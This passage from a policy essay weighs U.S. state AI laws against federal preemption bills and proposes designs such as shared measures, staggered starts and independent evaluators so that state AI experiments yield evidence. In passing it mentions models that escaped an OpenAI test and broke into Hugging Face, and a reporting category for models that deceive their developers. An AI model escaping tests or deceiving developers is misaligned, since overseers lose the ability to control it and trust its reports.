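The last four duties leave researchers without a comparison group, but they burden other states to very different degrees. A safety plan that California requires places no burden on people in Ohio and may be useful to them. Only the last duty clearly matches Frazier's argument, and none of the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois specifies how a company must train a model. His draft federal bill would still override state requirements for safety testing, which a company could usually meet with one set of tests.

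A rule is easier to study when its effects stay within one state, as those of the election laws do. Gueorguieva and colleagues could compare campaigns because each candidate runs in one state, and a candidate for one state's legislature has no reason to follow another state's labelling law. But no court case has yet settled which uses of AI these laws cover, so states have learned little about enforcement even from them.

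### When companies follow the strictest rule everywhere

Companies may give all their users the version of a product that meets the strictest state's rules, even when they could limit it to that state. R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* calls this the "California Effect". Frazier adds that it would undermine the sandboxes in Utah and Texas, because a company that has already changed its product to satisfy California has less freedom to test something different in those states.

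A company that can sort its users by state will probably choose whichever approach costs less. Suppose a chatbot company has 10 million users, one million of them in a state with a new rule, and would spend $300,000 a year to run a separate version for that state.

| Cost of the rule per user | Cost of following it in one state | Cost of following it everywhere | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
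| 1 cent | $310,000 | $100,000 | Everywhere |
| 10 cents | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | One state |

For any one state rule, a company pays either to make a separate version for that state or to comply nationwide, not both. Companies therefore tend to follow a rule nationwide when compliance is cheap and only in that state when it is expensive.

The same choice affects what researchers can learn. A reminder that appears every three hours costs a chatbot company very little, so the company may show it to everyone, which leaves no comparison group. Strict age checks cost more and drive some users away, so companies are more likely to limit them to the states that require them. Researchers may therefore be best able to measure the effects of the rules that burden companies most. This is only a tendency, because companies may adopt a strict rule everywhere for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits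 or bad publicity.

### How Congress handled earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has usually overridden state rules on new technologies after conflicting laws began to multiply but before they were well established, and that it has usually replaced them with a federal rule.

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers treated the state as a special case, but asked for a national standard once New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but let California seek waivers to keep stricter ones. Carmakers could cope with two standards but not many more, so the compromise kept the patchwork manageable while leaving two standards to compare.

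Vermont's experiment ended much sooner. In 2014 the state passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a bill replacing it with a much weaker federal rule. Most experts thought the food posed no extra risk, so there was a good case for stopping a misleading label. But a month was far too short to show what the law did to food prices or sales.

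Congress created the federal aviation agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that had been flying under separate rules. In shared airspace, differences between rules can be dangerous, and nothing learned from comparing them would justify the crashes. Differences between state rules on chatbots or hiring software carry no comparable danger.

A national rule can also be burdensome. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame the federal regulators of nuclear power and medicines for slowing innovation. Technology companies have not always wanted a national rule. The Center for American Progress, in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, says that the companies now objecting to a patchwork of state rules opposed federal privacy bills that would have replaced many state laws with one standard.

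### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to discourage the laws without Congress. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also made states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows.

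According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*, the order singled out two kinds of law for the department's list: those that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and those that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The second kind matters more for learning, because disclosure is nearly all a state can hope to gain from a law on frontier models.

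The broadband programme has $42.45 billion, and states expected to have about $21 billion left after paying for new connections. According to Lawfare, the order relies on the government's power to judge whether a state's plans for this money serve the public interest. That power probably doesn't extend to a state's AI laws, since a chatbot law, for example, has little to do with laying cable.

The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to list the onerous laws, and the guidance on broadband money, due on 11 March, was also late. In September the government said that some of the money would go to a new round of bidding and promised to explain other uses later (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). At the end of the month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of the money (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment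 Funds*).

The White House published its proposals for a federal AI law in March 2026. According to the National Governors Association's summary, states would keep, among other things, their general laws on fraud and child protection, planning rules for data centres, and control over their own use of AI. They could not regulate how companies develop AI or punish developers when other people misuse their models. Frazier proposes a similar division, but the White House would also override state laws that "unduly burden" lawful uses of AI, which could include many of the rules on AI use that he would leave to the states. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the plan put the federal government in conflict with both Republican-led and Democratic-led states.

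The pressure worked in several states. In Tennessee, Republican senator Ken Yager presented a bill on frontier models and companion chatbots in late March. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment removing the frontier-model provisions. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill met opposition because the state might lose $900 million in broadband money, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Utah's frontier bill died after the White House letter, and bills in Nebraska and Florida stalled or changed. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that Virginia's legislators also held back because of the threat to broadband money.

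States kept legislating anyway. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 1,539 AI bills introduced and 280 enacted during the year. Legislators increasingly focused on child safety, which the order had exempted.

### Paying states not to act

Race to the Top and the broadband threat both use federal money to influence state laws, but they push in opposite directions.

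| | Race to the Top | The broadband threat |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | $4.35 billion in new grants | About $21 billion that states already expected |
| Condition | Adopt reforms | Avoid "onerous" AI laws |
| How states knew what counted | A published scale of 500 points | No list by the March deadline |
| Danger for evidence | Too few states without the reforms | Too few states with the laws |

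A fully effective broadband threat would therefore hamper researchers much as Race to the Top did, because both make states more alike.

The vagueness of the threat makes it more powerful, because legislators who don't know which laws count as onerous have a reason to drop any bill that might. If legislators in Missouri thought there was only a 10% chance that their bill would cost the state $900 million, the expected loss would still be $90 million. Legislators could rarely show that an AI bill's benefits were that large, especially before the state had tried it.

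The loss of evidence differs from bill to bill. Utah's frontier bill would have covered much the same models as California's law, so researchers could not have compared the two states' results, although Utah's officials might have received their own reports. Missouri's liability bill could have produced more evidence, because the state's courts would have decided who pays when AI harms somebody in Missouri. Researchers could then have compared Missouri's claims and insurance costs with those of its neighbours.

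The order also directed federal agencies to consider making other grants conditional on states' AI laws. According to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*, a state could qualify by not passing a conflicting law or by agreeing not to enforce one during the grant period. The second option could mislead researchers, because the law would still be on the books and a study that counted statutes would include the state among those that had tried it. If nothing changed there, the researchers might conclude that the rule doesn't work even though nobody had enforced it.

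## What would make state AI experiments informative

Other governments would learn more from state AI experiments if states agreed in advance what to count, started at different times and let outsiders measure the results. Three federal proposals would change what states may do about AI. Each would produce some evidence, but none would require states to evaluate their rules on how people use AI, the rules researchers could most easily compare.

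### Waivers for state experiments

Frazier's draft statute, the UNITE-AI Act, is the most direct attempt to turn state AI laws into experiments. It would bar states from regulating AI development for three years, but a state could still try a rule if it got a waiver from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The state would have to write an end date into the law, no more than 18 months after its start, collect data on the law's effects, and publish interim and final reports. NIST could specify the measures so that researchers could compare trials across states. Towards the end of the three years, a commission of experts from state governments, companies, universities and civil society would advise Congress on whether to continue.

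The draft would require a state to commit to an evaluation at the right time, before it got a waiver, as i3 and the welfare waivers did. NIST could revoke the waiver if the state did not carry out the evaluation. But the draft does not require a comparison group, and a state could choose its own evaluators, including people from industry. Medicaid's evaluations had weak comparison groups even though federal officials required a report.

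A bigger problem is that the waivers cover only rules on AI development, so only those rules would need an evaluation. Frazier would merely encourage end dates and reviews for rules on AI use. Yet development rules are the ones that usually leave researchers with no unaffected state for comparison. A state seeking a waiver would also have to certify that its law was written to limit effects on people elsewhere. If, as Frazier argues, rules on training always have such effects, few laws would qualify.

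The schedule is also too tight. NIST would take about four months to decide on an application, including a month for public comments, and the commission would have to convene at least six months before the three years ended. For an 18-month trial to finish by then, a state would have to apply within eight months of the act's passage. A second state that waited for the first state's results would have only ten months before every waiver expired, even if the first state applied on the day the act passed. The first trial would end in month 22, and the second could start in month 26.

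### What 18 months can show

Take the hospital example again, in which ten states would expect 20 injuries a year from AI dosing tools if they did nothing. Over 18 months they would expect 30. If r is the smallest cut that a study would reliably detect, the earlier formula gives:

√30 − √(30 × (1 − r)) = 1.4

Since √30 is 5.48, the second square root must be 4.08, which means 16.6 injuries with the rule. That is 55% of 30, so r is 45%.

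Without the rule, we would expect 30 injuries, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so a count of 19 or fewer would be statistically significant. A rule that cut injuries by 45% would lower the expected count to 16.5 and produce a significant result about 78% of the time, close to the required 80%. If researchers had to use the other forty states to estimate the trend without the rule, the smallest detectable cut would rise to about 49%.

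A single state would expect only three injuries in 18 months. If its rule prevented all of them, it would record none, but a state without the rule would also record none about 5% of the time.

The results are much better if the states count something more common. Suppose pharmacists catch 100 wrong doses for every one that injures a patient:

| What the states count | Expected in ten states over 18 months | Smallest cut ten states would detect | Smallest cut one state would detect |
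|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 30 | 45% | None reliably |
| Wrong doses caught in time | 3,000 | 5% | 16% |

An 18-month limit therefore works for frequent events but is nearly useless for rare ones. A calculation like this one would be a better way to set each law's end date.

The draft would also make it hard to get ten states to test the same rule. NIST could approve only a new or well-reasoned approach that did not "simply duplicate efforts underway elsewhere", and the ten states might fail that condition, although Frazier's own description of an experiment includes replication as its last step.

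### Proving the benefit first

An applicant would also have to show that its law was likely to bring substantial benefits. If the law might slow AI development, the state would need "compelling evidence" that the gain in safety justified the slowdown. States rarely have such evidence about a rule that nobody has tried. A state could cite results from another state, but NIST might then reject the application as a duplicate.

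There is a reasonable case for some test of this kind. Frazier compares his scheme to the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of clinical trials, in which a drug company must give grounds for thinking a drug is safe enough to test on people. But the company does not have to prove that the drug works before running the trial. NIST could borrow i3's tiers and give untested rules a waiver that covers only a few companies.

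Frazier defends the 18 months on the grounds that developers take roughly that long to produce a major new model. A five-year trial might mostly measure products that people had stopped using. This is a strong argument for short-lived rules about how a particular product behaves, such as how often a chatbot must remind users that it is a machine, but a weaker one for rules about what people do. Whether a pharmacist's check catches errors will still matter after several generations of dosing software, even if the answer changes as the software improves.

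Hospitals could also go on recording wrong doses after the rule lapsed, which would cost little and give researchers more data.

### Two bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, a narrower bill based on part of the draft. Both proposals would move the regulation of frontier models from the states to the federal government.

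| | UNITE-AI draft | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Rules on AI development, unless the state has a waiver | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents |
| For how long | Three years | Three years | No end date in the section on state laws |
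| What states would keep | Rules on AI use within the state | General laws and rules on AI after its release | General laws, rules on AI use, child protection and their own use of AI |
| Evidence it would produce | States' reports on laws with waivers | Incident reports, and audits every six months that would also lapse after three years | Incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audits, and yearly totals from 2028 |

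Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports, citing Trahan's office, that the June draft would have overridden California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The draft would also have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although state attorneys general could have enforced the federal version.

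Researchers would lose little ability to compare states if a federal law replaced those frontier laws, because the same few companies serve every state. The contents of the reports matter more, and the federal ones would probably cover more in one respect. Most of California's incident categories require an injury, but the FRONTIER Act would count any "loss of control" of a model. That would probably have covered the models that escaped OpenAI's test and broke into Hugging Face, depending on how officials interpreted the phrase. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports, so officials in Ohio could see information that California now keeps confidential.

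The July bill was also worse than the June draft because it narrowed what companies had to report. The June draft also covered any failure of a model's safety measures, even if nobody was hurt. The July bill replaced that with harm from an actual catastrophe and kept California's narrow category for models that deceive their developers. A company whose safeguards failed without catastrophic harm or such deception might have nothing to report.

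The largest companies would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The assessors would send their reports directly to the Commerce Department, and the companies would publish redacted copies. The assessments would cover models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders now know least about. They could show how well safeguards work but not what the federal law had changed, because the law would apply to every large developer.

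Relying on one federal office to collect the data is risky. The Education Department's research arm lost most of its staff within a year, and if that happened to a federal AI office, states could not replace its reports with their own. The June draft would also have ended the federal AI standards center's legal authority after three years, about when its data might have started to show useful trends.

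### Is three years too long?

More than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter asking Congress to reject any override of state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They warned that the June draft could remove laws on models trained on child abuse material, and that companies would use it in court to challenge laws it was not meant to cover. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, argued that people need to be able to respond to AI "in real time".

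Fiefia argued that Congress should build a framework instead of imposing the earlier ten-year ban. The June draft would have combined a framework with a three-year freeze, so that argument applies less to it. But three years is still long by the standard Frazier uses to justify his 18-month trials. If a generation of models lasts 18 months, a three-year freeze covers two generations, and a state that learned something alarming from the first could not regulate the development of the second.

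Supporters of the bills answer that these risks need one national response. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), California Democrat Scott Peters says uniform standards are better than a "fifty-state patchwork". That argument is much weaker for state rules that only require companies to provide more information.

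### A federal minimum that states may exceed

Congress could instead set a floor, meaning a minimum standard that states may exceed. The Center for American Progress points to the Clean Air Act, which sets federal baseline standards and lets states adopt stronger protections. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor into a ceiling.

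A floor that made every state count AI incidents in the same way would let researchers compare states that stopped at the minimum with states that went further. Researchers could not easily judge the minimum itself, because every state would have it. A floor also would not solve Frazier's problem with training, so it suits rules on AI use and reporting better.

In *AI Federalism*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues for deciding such questions gradually, using the history of electricity as an example. Cities were the main regulators of electricity until states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on sales across state lines, Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have sensibly made that division when people first wired their homes, because generating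 stations then served only the few miles around them.

Two of his principles follow from this. Congress should override state laws only on subjects where it has set its own policy, and it should choose narrow categories of law that people already understand. A federal law on incident reports would then replace state laws on that subject but not those on self-driving cars. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to meeting these principles, since it would itself regulate the three subjects it would take from the states. The June draft was further from meeting them. State legislators who opposed it complained that it would override laws on developing any model without replacing them with a federal framework.

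Bullock accepts that early state rules could lock in a bad approach, which is the best argument for Congress to act first. He thinks the danger is still speculative, because current state laws place no significant burden on developers. Acting gradually also has a weakness, because Congress can learn from state laws only if they produce results. California had published no incident totals under its frontier AI law when the two House bills were written.

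### After the November elections

Neither bill has become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must start again, and Democrats will then control both houses.

Writing the day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with narrower limits on state laws. He acknowledges that the president would still have to sign it, and Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that President Trump keeps his veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the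 White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, and Hashim's highest projections gave Democrats 56 and 261.

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) describes changes she is making to the FRONTIER Act. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, developers would have to report near misses, and the government could order developers to fix a problem or pause a model. The near-miss reports would add the most evidence, because near misses are far more common than disasters and don't require anyone to get hurt.

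### Grants that could pay for comparisons

The federal government could also learn from state AI projects through its grants. In July 2025 the Education Department proposed a priority for AI in its competitive grants, which would let officials favour applicants who plan to teach about AI or use it in teaching. The priority does not by itself require a comparison group, and whether anyone evaluates a project depends on the grant programme. The successor to i3 requires an independent evaluation of every project, so funding an AI tutor there should produce better evidence than funding the same tutor through a programme without that rule.

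The National Science Foundation's state hubs, which are meant to help people and small organisations adopt AI, could be a good place to run trials. If 400 people applied for 200 places on a training course, a hub could allocate the places by lottery and compare the two groups a year later. That would cost little more than the follow-up survey.

### A minimum design

The school and welfare programmes suggest four requirements for a state AI experiment.

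| Requirement | What happened without it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome measures | States changed their tests during Race to the Top, which interrupted their own records | Staff time, starting before the policy does |
| Staggered start dates | States that lost the competition passed many of the same reforms as the winners | Some people wait longer |
| Independent evaluators | The company's own doctors judged the AI in Utah's first prescription trial | Up to a few million dollars per large trial |
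| A public registry | Medicaid evaluations arrived years late or left out the main question | A small office, and some embarrassment |

States with and without the policy should begin counting the same events at least a year before it starts. These should include common events, such as wrong doses caught in time, as well as injuries.

Staggered starts are easiest within one state. Suppose 60 school districts want an AI tutor, and the state draws lots so that 30 start this autumn and 30 a year later. If districts' average scores typically differ by 0.1 SD for other reasons, the smallest effect that the trial would reliably detect is:

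2.8 × 0.1 × √(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.07 SD

That is about how much pupils' scores typically improve as their teacher gains three years of experience. If the state tested pupils in spring, the results would also arrive before the second group started, so officials could still change or cancel the plan.

Nobody can order state legislatures to start a law on different dates, but Congress or a foundation could pay states that agree to pass the same law to accept start dates drawn by lot. The payment would need to cover the whole cost of the evaluation to overcome free-riding. The states would also have to keep the law's wording and enforcement similar.

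The evaluators should answer to whoever pays for the trial, not to the company whose product they are testing, and they should be hired before the policy starts. They would record their main measure, comparison group and report date in the registry in advance. The clearinghouse that Frazier wants NIST to run could hold these records. It should also list whether a state is enforcing its law, since some may agree not to in return for federal money.

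Evaluating state AI experiments would cost little by federal standards. New York's evaluation of one Medicaid programme cost $3.9 million, and i3 spent about $145,000 per grant on expert advice for evaluators. Ten trials at those prices would cost about $40 million, or 13% of the $300 million that the June draft would have authorised over three years for the federal AI standards center. Many would cost less, because schools and hospitals already keep most of the records.

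The most serious objection to a staggered rollout is that it delays help for people who need it. If officials already know that a safeguard prevents serious harm, they should not hold it back to produce a comparison group. Usually, though, they don't know, and a state rarely has enough trainers or inspectors to start everywhere at once. Drawing lots is then a fair way to decide who goes first. The evaluators should look at the results partway through, so that the state can stop the experiment early if one group is clearly worse off.

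Officials may also dislike a design that could publicly show that their policy failed, and this objection is harder to answer. States objected to control groups in the welfare trials too, but accepted them because they could not get a waiver otherwise. A voluntary scheme has no such leverage, so it would probably attract the states most confident in their policies. The results might then be too favourable to apply elsewhere. Race to the Top's winners were likewise unlike other states.

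Shared measures have a drawback, because people pay attention to what the government counts. A hospital might record fewer dosing errors without making fewer, so evaluators would have to check a sample of patient files. This design also can't test rules on how companies train AI models. For those rules, the most states can usefully share is one definition of an incident and the reports based on it.

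States could begin without Congress. James Maroney's group of legislators already works on common rules, and it could also agree on what data to collect. Legislatures considering companion chatbot bills in 2027 could adopt the same definitions and ask crisis lines to start recording now how many callers were referred by a chatbot. States that pass the same bill could then stagger its start by a year, in an order drawn by lot.
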